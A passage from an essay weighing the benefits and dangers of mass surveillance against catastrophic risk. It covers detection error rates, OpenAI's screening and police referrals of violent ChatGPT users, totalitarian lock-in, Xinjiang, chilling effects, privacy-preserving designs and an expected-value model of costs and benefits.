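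| Rule | Attackers caught | Attackers missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 8,118 | 82 | 8.2 million |
| Flag only if both checks are positive | 8,037 | 163 | 8,200 |
| Flag if either check is positive | 8,199 | About 1 | 16.4 million |

If a system raised an alarm only when two tests were both positive, about half of its alarms would be genuine, but it would miss twice as many attackers. If one positive test were enough, it would miss almost no attackers but raise twice as many false alarms. Combining these rules could work even better, perhaps with one sensitive test to find possible attackers and several strict ones to clear the innocent.

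The benefit of repeated checks depends mostly on the assumption that their errors are independent. Software that wrongly flags a home brewer on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday, and someone who has learned to fool it will fool it on both days. Repeated checks help greatly only if they use different kinds of evidence, such as a recording and a laboratory test.

AI can reduce the work of checking. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a new classifier for detecting images of child sexual abuse. In early tests it flagged 48 per cent fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). That would nearly halve the work of human reviewers. A similar improvement in the example with one check would still leave more than 500 innocent people flagged for every attacker.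 Images of abuse are easier to judge than preparations for an attack, because possessing the image is itself a crime, while a reviewer who sees someone buying chemicals has to work out why.

### What AI companies do with violent conversations

AI companies already run a limited version of such a system, since they screen their users' conversations for signs of violence.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes screening software that examines what users write and how they behave, looking for patterns across long conversations as well as in single messages. Trained staff read the flagged conversations in context. They dismiss some, close some accounts, and pass the most worrying cases to colleagues for a deeper investigation. If the company finds an "imminent and credible" risk to other people, it tells the police. A user does not have to name a target, a weapon and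 a date for this to happen.

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to the authorities between July and September 2026 (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), or roughly one for every five million of its billion or so users. Rijo notes that the company did not say how many of these reports led to arrests or charges, or which countries they concerned. It also did not say how many users its software had flagged by mistake. If the software had wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of a billion users, staff would have had to review a million innocent people. The company has promised a fuller report in early 2027.

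Reports of child abuse material are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because American law requires companies to report such material. But the difference also reflects how much harder it is to judge whether somebody will carry out a threat than to recognize abuse material.

The screening has had some successes. In *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she often visited. OpenAI informed the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he did not own the guns he had boasted about, so it is hard to know whether he would have killed her.

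A Brazilian case is less clear. Rijo reports that police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

The worst known failure came in Canada. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an 18-year-old who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed her case and some wanted to alert the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Managers decided the danger was not imminent or credible enough to do so, and the company only closed her account. In February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school, and then herself.

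She had also opened a second account. OpenAI has systems to keep banned users from returning, but it found the second account only after the police published her name, as paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports. OpenAI says that under its new rules it would have reported the first account.

If OpenAI reported every user who resembled the Tumbler Ridge attacker, it would probably also report people who never hurt anyone. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes a teenager in Texas who spent hours acting out a shooting at his own school with ChatGPT, and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. Before the attack in Tumbler Ridge, his case would have looked much like the attacker's. OpenAI didn't report him either,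 and as far as its employees know he has not hurt anyone.

According to Mint, OpenAI used to report about 15 to 30 cases a year. If it keeps reporting more than 200 a quarter, the yearly number will be at least about 27 times as high. These figures cannot show whether the company is finding many more dangerous people or sending the police to many more harmless ones.

Even less is known about weapons capable of mass destruction. OpenAI forbids users to develop weapons, but its total for reports to police doesn't show how many concerned weapons. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* describes a lawsuit claiming that OpenAI's software flagged a man's account over "mass casualty weapons" and that a human reviewer then restored it. Police later arrested him over bomb threats and an assault. No court has yet tested the claim about OpenAI, and nothing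 in the article suggests that the man could have built such a weapon.

Other companies have published less. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two cases in six weeks in which Anthropic reported users to the police, and says the company had published no threshold for either.

These cases mostly involve people who described violence openly to a chatbot. Someone who wanted to make a pathogen, and knew that the company might read his messages, could pose as a vaccine researcher or ask each question from a different account. Screening is therefore likely to catch careless people more often than careful ones. It can still be worthwhile, because a beginner who needs a chatbot's help may also be bad at hiding his purpose. But a company can screen messages without any government recording what people do at home.

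### What better accuracy would not fix

The calculations above assume that the system covers everybody. A country that refused to take part and had 1 per cent of the world's population would contain about 82 of the 8,200 would-be attackers, as many as the imaginary software would miss worldwide. Other would-be attackers could move there. The remaining states might search everyone who crossed the border, but they could not search for a disease that travellers carried unknowingly.

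Some people inside participating states would probably escape the cameras too. Governments would hesitate to upload recordings from their weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies, since a spy who broke into the system could watch them. Yet insiders there have access to dangerous materials that ordinary people lack. Somebody would also have the power to switch the system off or hide a recording, however closely supervisors watched the officers who ran it.

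Attackers are hardest to find when their work looks ordinary until the end. A vaccine researcher and an attacker might grow the same virus with the same equipment and differ only in how they intend to use it. If the attacker's first unusual act is to open a container in a crowded station, even software that recognises this instantly and never makes a mistake will be too late to prevent the release.

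## What new dangers would mass surveillance create?

A system that could find every would-be attacker could also find a journalist's source or the organisers of a strike. Whoever controlled it would decide whom to look for, and might use it to stop anyone else from ever taking control.

### How tyrannies end

Totalitarian lock-in would occur if a repressive regime became so secure that it lasted indefinitely. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers how this might happen. The best-known totalitarian regimes did not last very long, and he asks whether that was inevitable or a matter of luck.

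| Way out | Example | What surveillance of everyone would do |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | Crowds in Romania turned on Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989 | Expose organisers before a crowd could form |
| Defection | The Romanian army changed sides within days | Expose plotters, but not doubts that they kept to themselves |
| Succession | Khrushchev followed Stalin, and Deng Xiaoping followed Mao | Perhaps expose reformers before they reached the top |
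| Foreign rivals | The Allies defeated Nazi Germany in 1945 | Little, unless the system covered the whole world |

Caplan thinks popular anger mattered less than most people suppose. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and it softened under successors who were unwilling to keep inflicting suffering on that scale. He thinks the main threat to a totalitarian regime is a secret sceptic who rises to the top of the ruling party. He therefore thinks better surveillance would make it easier to root out dissent but is "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer".

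East Germany is some evidence for this. *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy* (Königs 2022) cites an estimate that roughly one in 30 East Germans informed for the regime. The regime still collapsed in 1989, once the Soviet Union made clear that it would not send troops to save it.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* takes the opposite view, that more sophisticated surveillance could greatly help totalitarian regimes to persist. This view seems more likely to be right about a system as thorough as Bostrom's. The night before he became Soviet leader in 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev told his wife that the country could not go on living as it was. By his own account, they talked in the garden because they suspected their home was bugged. A freedom tag would have recorded the conversation. Caplan thinks the Soviet Union could have survived if the leadership had considered only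 hardliners for Gorbachev's job. He expects brain scans or genetic tests to identify sceptics one day, but recordings of all of a candidate's private conversations might identify them almost as well.

Foreign rivals matter most in Caplan's account because they also affect succession. Communist officials lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but it then falls behind and may become easy to conquer. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no rivals.

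Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5 per cent. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and 25 per cent, or 250 times higher, if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses. Bostrom's surveillance system would work against a pandemic weapon only if every state took part, and he says that a strong global authority could compel reluctant states to join. An authority able to impose surveillance everywhere may therefore add more to the risk of lasting totalitarianism than the surveillance itself.

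Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect against a totalitarian one. Caplan replied that any world government would probably start out democratic, and that the danger was what it might become later. Bostrom has since acknowledged much the same problem. A world government would be a "single point of failure", because a harmful ideology would only have to capture one institution, which might then never allow anyone to try an alternative.

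### When is a tyranny an existential catastrophe?

A permanent world tyranny counts as an existential risk under Bostrom's original definition, reproduced in Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, because it would "permanently and drastically curtail" humanity's potential. Someone who defends mass surveillance as protection against existential risk must therefore also count the existential risk that surveillance adds.

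A very long tyranny is not always an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, says a regime counts as one if it destroys almost all of humanity's chances of a good future, even if it doesn't last for millions of years. If people could still recover fully after it fell, he would call it a dark age. Caplan's 5 per cent estimate covers both kinds, since it includes any world tyranny that lasts a thousand years. 80,000 Hours puts the risk of a truly perpetual tyranny much lower, because most long-lasting regimes would eventually end.

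The definition of existential catastrophe also matters. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether the term should refer to a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, which is the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. If a world tyranny had a 1 per cent chance of ever falling, humanity would still have the potential for a good future, but about 99 per cent of that future's expected value would be gone.

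### The people who already have the weapons

If Kemp is right that the main danger comes from governments and large companies, mass surveillance would give more power to the actors who hold the most destructive weapons. It could also make governments worse at noticing disasters. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news because it sounds like dissent. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

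A government that recorded everything might learn of a problem that nobody dared to report, but an official would still have to show the leader the recording and might be just as afraid to do so. Caplan allows that totalitarian states can be very good at tasks that need only force and resources, citing Stalin's atomic bomb. This offers little reassurance, because those tasks include building weapons.

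### How the purpose expands

The vulnerable world hypothesis supports surveillance only to detect acts that nearly everyone condemns. But a system is hard to limit to that purpose once it holds information that would be useful for something else.

Data collected for one purpose can later be used for another, as happened with Singapore's contact-tracing app, TraceTogether. The government introduced it in 2020 to track Covid-19, and ministers said that nobody would use the data for anything else. In January 2021 the government admitted that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police access to serious crimes. Each new use of a system can seem reasonable, since most people would want the police to catch a murderer. A government that had recordings of everyone would find it hard to explain to a victim's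 family why detectives could not look at them.

A surveillance system built to counter terrorism can treat ordinary behaviour as suspicious, as one did in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. After several deadly attacks, including one in which assailants with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station in 2014, the authorities built a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines information from cameras, checkpoints, phones and police visits. Human Rights Watch examined the code of the system's police app and reported in 2019 that it prompted officers to investigate people who used too much electricity, avoided the front door or rarely spoke to their neighbours.

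In leaked documents that journalists later published, officials reported that the platform had flagged about 24,400 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. They sent about 15,700 of them (64 per cent) to detention camps that the government called training centres, and arrested about 700 more on criminal charges. In Bostrom's design, by contrast, an alarm leads to a question from an officer.

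China was a dictatorship before it built the platform, and its government may always have meant to suppress Uyghur culture as well as terrorism. Xinjiang is therefore better evidence of what the technology makes possible than of what a democracy would do with it. The system also depended on a huge number of police officers and officials, some of whom stayed in Uyghur homes.

AI could replace many of these people. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found in 2023 that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that later unrest was smaller where they had bought more. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn the authorities when Uyghurs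 travelled. OpenAI's report does not establish that anyone built the system.

Democracies are also using AI to look for people with particular opinions. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support for Hamas, and cancel some of their visas. That September a federal judge ruled that the government's wider policy of arresting and deporting foreign academics and students for pro-Palestinian speech violated the constitution. The courts provided a check that Uyghurs did not have, but only after the arrests.

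Königs argues that citizens of established democracies should worry about this kind of change, because a later government could inherit a system that an earlier one had used responsibly. Even healthy democracies have a mixed record on surveillance. In the 1960s, for example, the FBI tapped Martin Luther King's telephone.

### Would people speak less freely?

Even if officials never misused the recordings, people might avoid saying or reading anything that could look suspicious. Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 gave researchers a chance to measure this "chilling effect", because Americans suddenly learned how much of their online activity the government could see. According to The Intercept, 87 per cent of Americans had heard about the disclosures.

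Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined whether people became less willing to read about terrorism on Wikipedia. The Washington Times (2016) reports that he compared traffic to 48 articles, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", before and after the news broke. According to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, he took the topics from a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security uses, and his data covered 32 months.

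Penney found an immediate and statistically significant fall in traffic, but accounts of its size differ. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the institute where he was a fellow, puts it at nearly 30 per cent, while The Intercept gives 20 per cent. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) notes that an earlier study of Google searches for sensitive terms found a fall of only 5 per cent.

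An article reposted by Strategic Study India (2016) suggests instead that traffic fell because months of news about the NSA distracted people from their earlier curiosity about terrorism. Citizen Lab gives one reason to doubt this. Traffic fell further for the topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive, which fits fear better than distraction. But the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, so some of the later fall could be a return to normal. Penney's study is good evidence that surveillance can deter people from lawful reading, but weak evidence of how many it deters.

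Many people seem to have changed their behaviour only because they heard that somebody might be watching, even though the government had not threatened anyone for reading Wikipedia. Königs argues that it would be irrational to object to a perfectly benign system, in which there is no risk that anyone will misuse the recordings or look at them without permission. He may be right, but people would still censor themselves if they did not believe that the system was benign. They might, however, get used to it, as they have got used to carrying phones that track them. Nobody has tested a system as intrusive as Bostrom's on a free population.

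### Less crime and more trust?

Bostrom also expects benefits. If surveillance nearly eliminated crime, governments could rely less on harsh punishments, and strangers might trust each other enough to do business or share things in new ways. An article in Gizmodo argues that few people would commit an assault or a burglary if they expected to be arrested within minutes.

A 2019 review of 40 years of research on CCTV found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras, with the largest reductions in car parks and no significant effect on violent crime. Bostrom's system would leave far fewer gaps and respond much faster, so it would probably reduce crime more, though people who are drunk or furious may still become violent without thinking about the police.

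There is also evidence that surveillance can reduce trust. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared East German counties where the secret police had recruited different numbers of informers. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less and earned less. Cameras might do less damage than informers, since people wouldn't have to wonder whether a friend was reporting on them. But if people behave honestly because a camera is on them, others learn little about whether they can be trusted without it.

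Perfect enforcement would also make bad laws worse. Königs worries about surveillance helping to enforce laws with disproportionate punishments. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967, and a freedom tag would have exposed almost every gay man in the country. The law changed partly because some men had defied it and could argue against it.

### Breaking into the system

A record of everyone's life would be very valuable to criminals and foreign governments. In 2004 and 2005, intruders broke into Vodafone's network in Greece, switched on equipment the company already had for legal police wiretaps, and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister.

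Criminals can also exploit surveillance cameras. In 2025 the US Justice Department's inspector general described how a hacker working for the Sinaloa drug cartel had used Mexico City's cameras to follow an FBI official and identify the people he met. The cartel used the information to intimidate potential informants, and killed some of them.

Someone planning to devastate civilisation could exploit Bostrom's system in the same way. They could find out when the guards at a laboratory changed shifts, or which scientist had gambling debts. A hostile state might watch another country's missile crews. The system would have to keep such people out for as long as it existed, and a single breach could give them recordings of almost everyone.

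### Could repression create more attackers?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarianism enlarges the "apocalyptic residual", the group of people who want to destroy the world. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance slowly becomes repression, repression makes more people want to destroy the world, and governments respond with more surveillance. He suggests that deradicalisation might work unusually well on such people, since many began with a moral objection to tyranny.

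Ćirković offers a novel and a theory rather than data. Most of the attackers in Torres's examples lived in democracies, as did the members of Aum Shinrikyo in Japan. Research on ordinary terrorism gives Ćirković some support, although wanting revenge on a government is very different from wanting to kill everyone. In a 2012 study of Israel between 1987 and 2004, Laura Dugan and Erica Chenoweth found that repressive measures against Palestinians generally did not reduce attacks, and that indiscriminate measures were sometimes followed by more attacks. Conciliatory measures were more often followed by fewer attacks.

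Repression would also have to create many more attackers to outweigh the benefit of a good surveillance system. If the system caught 99 per cent of attackers, repression would have to multiply their number by more than 100 before more of them got through than with no system. If it caught half, repression would only have to more than double their number.

A smaller increase would still matter when one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe. If repression doubled the number of attackers, the imaginary software that missed 82 of them would miss 164. If each had a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from 56 per cent to 1 − 0.99<sup>164</sup>, or about 81 per cent.

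### Systems that reveal less

Engineers can reduce some of these dangers by limiting what anyone sees. With encrypted matching, a computer can check whether something is on a list of forbidden items without revealing the item or the rest of the list. SecureDNA, a free service, uses this kind of method to screen DNA orders while keeping customers' sequences private.

Even with encrypted matching, someone has to decide what goes on the list of things to search for. In 2021 Apple planned to use it to find known images of child abuse among photos uploaded from iPhones. Its staff would have learned nothing about an account until about 30 pictures matched. Critics warned that a government could order the company to search for other images, such as political ones, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year. Matching also works best for things that have already been identified. It could find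 a known pathogen sequence in a DNA order, but could not determine what somebody was growing in a kitchen.

Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system operates, and each official sees only the information needed for each decision. Suppose five people each hold a key, and each has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an abuse. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 100,000. If one government appoints all five, they are hardly independent, and the chance could be close to 10 per cent or higher.

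Requiring more keys also makes it harder to act in an emergency. If all five key-holders were needed and each had a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable or refusing a justified request, the system would fail to open 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). Letting any three of the five open it would make such failures rare but abuse easier.

### Letting citizens watch officials

Another proposal is to let everyone see everyone, including the people in charge. The Uehiro Centre's *Enlightened surveillance* (2013) argues that companies and religious organisations would behave better if the public could see how they treated people. It also suggests that people might be less prejudiced against strangers whose lives they could see, though it acknowledges the risk of enforced conformity.

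Watching officials does not always change what they do. In a Washington, D.C., trial reported in 2017, researchers randomly assigned body-worn cameras to about half of some 2,200 police officers. The cameras had no detectable effect on complaints or the use of force. But the police controlled the recordings, and officers might be more careful if anyone could watch them live.

Mutual transparency would also leave most of the inequality of power in place, because officials can arrest citizens they see breaking the law, while citizens can only complain about officials who do. Governments would insist on exceptions for weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies, where public scrutiny is most needed and the secrets are most dangerous. Caplan recommends combining individual freedom with heavy scrutiny of government, which requires openness only from the government.

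| Danger | Encrypted matching | Several key-holders | Everyone can watch everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials browse recordings | Much less likely | Less likely | Officials no longer need permission |
| Outsiders steal secrets | Less likely, as there is less to steal | Harder, if they need several keys | They need not steal what is already public |
| New purposes | Still possible, if someone changes the list | Less likely while the key-holders are independent | Easier for the public to notice |
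| Guarded speech | Less, if people trust the system | Less, if people trust the system | Probably more |
| Lock-in | Little protection | Little protection once one group controls all the keys | Some protection, until the rulers exempt themselves |

Bostrom argues that building a surveillance system carefully in calm times might even reduce the risk of totalitarianism, if it made a rushed and more dangerous project unnecessary later. This would work only if the safeguards survived an emergency. A frightened government could remove them from an existing system much faster than it could build a new system.

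## Do the benefits of mass surveillance exceed its costs?

Comparing the catastrophes that mass surveillance might prevent with the tyranny it might make permanent requires a common scale. A convenient one is the expected loss of humanity's future value. A 1 per cent chance of extinction is an expected loss of 1 per cent of that value, as is a 2 per cent chance of a permanent tyranny that destroys half of it.

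### A simple model

The benefit of mass surveillance is R × s × t × e. The table explains the four inputs and gives two values for each, which are illustrations rather than estimates.

| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| R: chance of an existential catastrophe this century, from any cause | 10% | 50% |
| s: share of that risk that comes from small actors | 10% | 80% |
| t: fraction of the small actors' share that targeted measures leave | 30% | 90% |
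| e: fraction of the remainder that mass surveillance stops | 50% | 80% |
| Benefit: R × s × t × e | 0.15 points | 28.8 points |

The main downside of mass surveillance is an expected loss of q × L, where q is how much it raises the probability of totalitarian lock-in and L is the share of the future's value that lock-in would destroy. It also has ordinary downsides, such as expense, lost privacy and guarded speech.

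In the low case, the benefit is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15 of a percentage point. If surveillance raises the chance of lock-in by 0.3 of a point, and lock-in destroys half the future's value, the expected loss is also 0.15 of a point. These cancel out, so the ordinary costs make surveillance a net loss. Powerful actors account for 9 of the 10 points of risk in this case, so a treaty that cut their share by a sixtieth would reduce risk as much as mass surveillance would.

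In the high case, the benefit is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 29 percentage points. Surveillance would have to raise the chance of lock-in by about 58 points to cancel that benefit. Anyone who accepted these inputs would find the system very hard to refuse, even though small actors would still pose about 7 points of risk and powerful ones 10.

### Which input decides the result?

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of them doubles the benefit. How much each input matters therefore depends on how far apart two informed people's estimates of it could be. The next table starts from the low case and moves one input at a time to its high value.

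| Input changed | Benefit |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 points |
| e, from 50% to 80% | 0.24 points |
| t, from 30% to 90% | 0.45 points |
| R, from 10% to 50% | 0.75 points |
| s, from 10% to 80% | 1.2 points |

The share of existential risk that comes from small actors affects the answer most, and Kemp and Bostrom disagree most about it. That share could also change quickly. If a technology removed a few hard steps from making a weapon, amateurs could become more likely than larger actors to cause a catastrophe.

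None of the four changes produces anywhere near 29 points alone. The high case needs all of them at once, and they are hard to reconcile. Targeted measures leave 90 per cent of the risk only if the weapon needs nothing unusual, but such a weapon is also hard for a camera to recognise. The imaginary software that caught 99 per cent of 8,200 attackers still left a 56 per cent chance that one of them would succeed, so e was only 44 per cent. At that value, the benefit in the high case falls to about 16 points, which is still enormous.

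A high value of t needs separate evidence, because calling a danger a Type-1 vulnerability doesn't prove that ordinary defences fail against it. Surveillance could also raise t if governments relied on it and neglected other defences. In the low case, the benefit would disappear if t rose from 30 to 60 per cent, because small actors would then pose as much risk with surveillance as without it.

In the low case, whether surveillance does more good than harm depends on how much it raises the risk of lock-in. Caplan's guesses imply that moving from many countries to a single world government would raise the chance of a lasting tyranny by about 25 percentage points. If surveillance required such a government, and the tyranny destroyed half the future's value, the expected loss would be about 12.5% of the future's value. That figure is too high, because Caplan's guesses cover the next thousand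 years and include tyrannies that eventually fall. But even a hundredth of that loss would nearly cancel the benefit.

### What published estimates can supply

The best-known estimates are in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the existential risk over the next century at about one in six. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports Ord's figures for particular dangers as 10 per cent for AI, about 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 0.1 per cent for nuclear war.

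These figures give a value for R but not for s, because Ord sorts risks by technology rather than by who causes them. If small actors caused every engineered pandemic, an assumption very generous to the case for surveillance, they would account for 3 of about 17 percentage points of risk, or 18 per cent. The benefit of surveillance would then be 0.45 of a point with the low values of t and e, and about 2.2 points with the high ones. Ord also assigns about 1 in 30 to unforeseen dangers, which could include a new weapon for small actors. Attributing all of this risk to small actors would raise their share to nearly 40 per cent, half the share assumed in the high case.

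Ord's estimates already allow for the efforts humanity will probably make to protect itself. Multiplying his estimates by t therefore counts some of those efforts twice and makes surveillance look slightly less useful than it would be.

Surveys and forecasts have similar gaps, and their questions differ too much for anyone to combine the answers.

| Source | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 | Will an engineered pandemic cause extinction before 2100? | 2% (median) |
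| The same participants | Will one kill at least a billion people? | 10% (median) |
| Machine learning researchers, 2022 | Will AI cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity? | 5% (median) |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website, 2025 | Will an engineered pathogen cut the population by a tenth within five years, before 2100? | 7.6% |

Shulman and Thornley got the last figure by multiplying two separate forecasts. They also warn that small changes in question wording produced implausible changes in the answers to an earlier survey of machine learning researchers.

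None of these questions covers who would cause the disaster, or how much risk would remain after governments had screened DNA orders and checked laboratory staff. A survey could include both topics. The answers would still be guesses, but they would be more relevant to surveillance than another estimate of the total risk.

### Huemer's case for tyranny

In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), Michael Huemer, a libertarian philosopher at the University of Colorado, takes the argument further than Bostrom does. He presents it as an important argument against liberty that he finds hard to answer. He admits he chose the title to attract readers, and he is not defending censorship or concentration camps.

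Huemer expects technology to keep becoming more powerful and cheaper to use, while remaining open to misuse. If these trends continue, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything with little money or effort. There are about 8 billion people and they vary enormously, so somebody will want to. Huemer thinks the species would be destroyed the next day. He told a reader that upbringing and law make murder rare, but they can't make it rare enough if everyone has the power to kill everyone else.

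Huemer considers three responses. Governments could restrict the most dangerous technologies, as they do with nuclear weapons, but there may be too many in future, and people may not recognise some of them in time. People could build defences, but attacking is usually cheaper. He recalls that the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that if they built a missile defence, the United States would build more missiles. The remaining response is to monitor everyone all the time, especially government officials. Huemer also lists "a better alternative" as a fourth option and asks his readers to fill it in.

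Huemer expects R, s and t all to approach 100 per cent, which would make the benefit of surveillance equal to e. But his assumptions make e very hard to raise. If each of 8,200 people would destroy the world unless stopped, surveillance would have to stop all but about one in 12,000 attackers to give humanity even a 50 per cent chance of surviving, since (1 − 1/12,000)<sup>8,200</sup> is about 0.5. Each new generation would add more attackers. Surveillance, like every other defence, would probably fail against a weapon that anyone could use within a day, so it is most useful against a narrower range of weapons that are easy to make but take time to prepare.

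The extrapolation is also doubtful. McNamara's point holds for missiles, but a population can stop an epidemic without protecting every person in it. One of Huemer's readers suggested making companies liable for what customers do with dangerous products, which would give the companies a strong reason to check who was buying. That might work for products as traceable as guns, though not for Bostrom's glass and batteries. Another reader argued that civilisation may grow as fast as the damage one person can do, perhaps by spreading to other planets. Huemer replied that weapons able to destroy a planet seem likely to arrive much sooner than permanent settlements on another one, and he is probably right.

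### Does a vast future settle the matter?

Huemer also argues that a tiny risk could justify drastic measures. If humanity lasts another million years with a population of 8 billion and a lifespan of 80 years, 100 trillion people will live in that time. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 million lives, although most people would laugh at anyone who worried about such a small risk.

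On these numbers, the 0.15-point benefit in the low case is worth 150 billion lives. At Bostrom's hypothetical price, a century of worldwide surveillance would cost about $115 trillion. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for preventing a death is about $7 million, and at that rate the same money could save about 16 million people. The benefit therefore looks about 9,000 times as large as the financial cost, but this doesn't by itself show that any reduction in existential risk would justify surveillance.

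But the future is just as large on the other side of the calculation. If N is the number of future lives and C is the ordinary cost measured in lives, the net benefit is:

N × (R × s × t × e − q × L) − C

A large N makes C unimportant, but it multiplies the harm of lock-in by as much as the benefit of survival. In the low case, the added risk of lock-in also removes 150 billion lives' worth of value, which cancels the benefit. The part of the formula in brackets is therefore zero, and remains zero when multiplied by 100 trillion.

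Because the stakes are so vast, the answer also depends on differences of a hundredth of a percentage point, and nobody can estimate the chance of a permanent tyranny that precisely. In the low case, changing the estimated increase in lock-in risk from 0.30 percentage points to 0.31 would produce a net loss equivalent to 5 billion lives, while changing it to 0.29 would produce a net gain of the same size.

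Bostrom writes that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for the ability to contain Type-1 threats. Under the formula, this holds whenever the benefit is greater than q × L, so the size of the future cannot establish his claim without estimates of both. The share of value lost can even be greater than 100 per cent, because a permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction if most people under it had lives so miserable they were not worth living.

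### Expected values built on guesses

Cremer and Kemp object to this way of reasoning. They think expected values are least reliable where the probabilities are very low and nobody has good evidence about them. It is unclear, for example, how anyone could check Ord's estimate of one in six. Yet putting a number on a personal judgment makes it look scientific, and can hide a moral judgment about which futures are valuable.

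They also cite the thought experiment of Pascal's mugging. A stranger who claims to be a wizard offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but unless Pascal gives the story an absurdly small probability, the expected reward is worth far more than the wallet. A surveillance agency could make the same kind of offer by promising a tiny chance of saving an immense future. Cremer and Kemp suggest that a danger should have to pass some plausibility test before society devotes much attention to it.

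Ignoring probabilities below a threshold would block the mugger's argument, but it could also lead a government to undervalue a general defence like surveillance, which Bostrom favours because it might protect against many dangers that nobody can name. If the threshold were one in 1,000, a government would ignore 50 separate technologies that each had a one-in-2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If these chances were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 2.5 per cent.

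The objection also applies to part of the critics' case, since the probability of lock-in is a guess too. Cremer and Kemp warn that surveillance could create entrenched authoritarianism, but give no probability for it. The critics have more history to draw on, because many governments have abused surveillance while no individual has ever destroyed a civilisation, though no tyranny has yet been global or permanent.

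The model is therefore more useful for working out what someone must believe to support the system, and is a poor way to decide whether to build it. For example, someone who thinks that small actors pose a tenth of the risk, and that targeted measures deal with most of that tenth, can support the system only if they also think the added risk of lock-in is tiny.

### What standard cost-benefit analysis supports

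Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend far more on preventing catastrophes, but they think the argument from the vast future would justify too much. A government that followed it consistently would impose extreme burdens on its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk, and would lose the support of most of them. They propose the test American regulators already use for road safety and pollution, which compares the cost of a measure with what people are willing to pay for a lower risk of death.

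Their package for the United States includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, testing of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 of a percentage point, and then calculate the benefit in four steps:

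1. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, the average American's risk of death falls by at least 0.1 × 5/9, or about 0.055 of a point.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth about $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting it at 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

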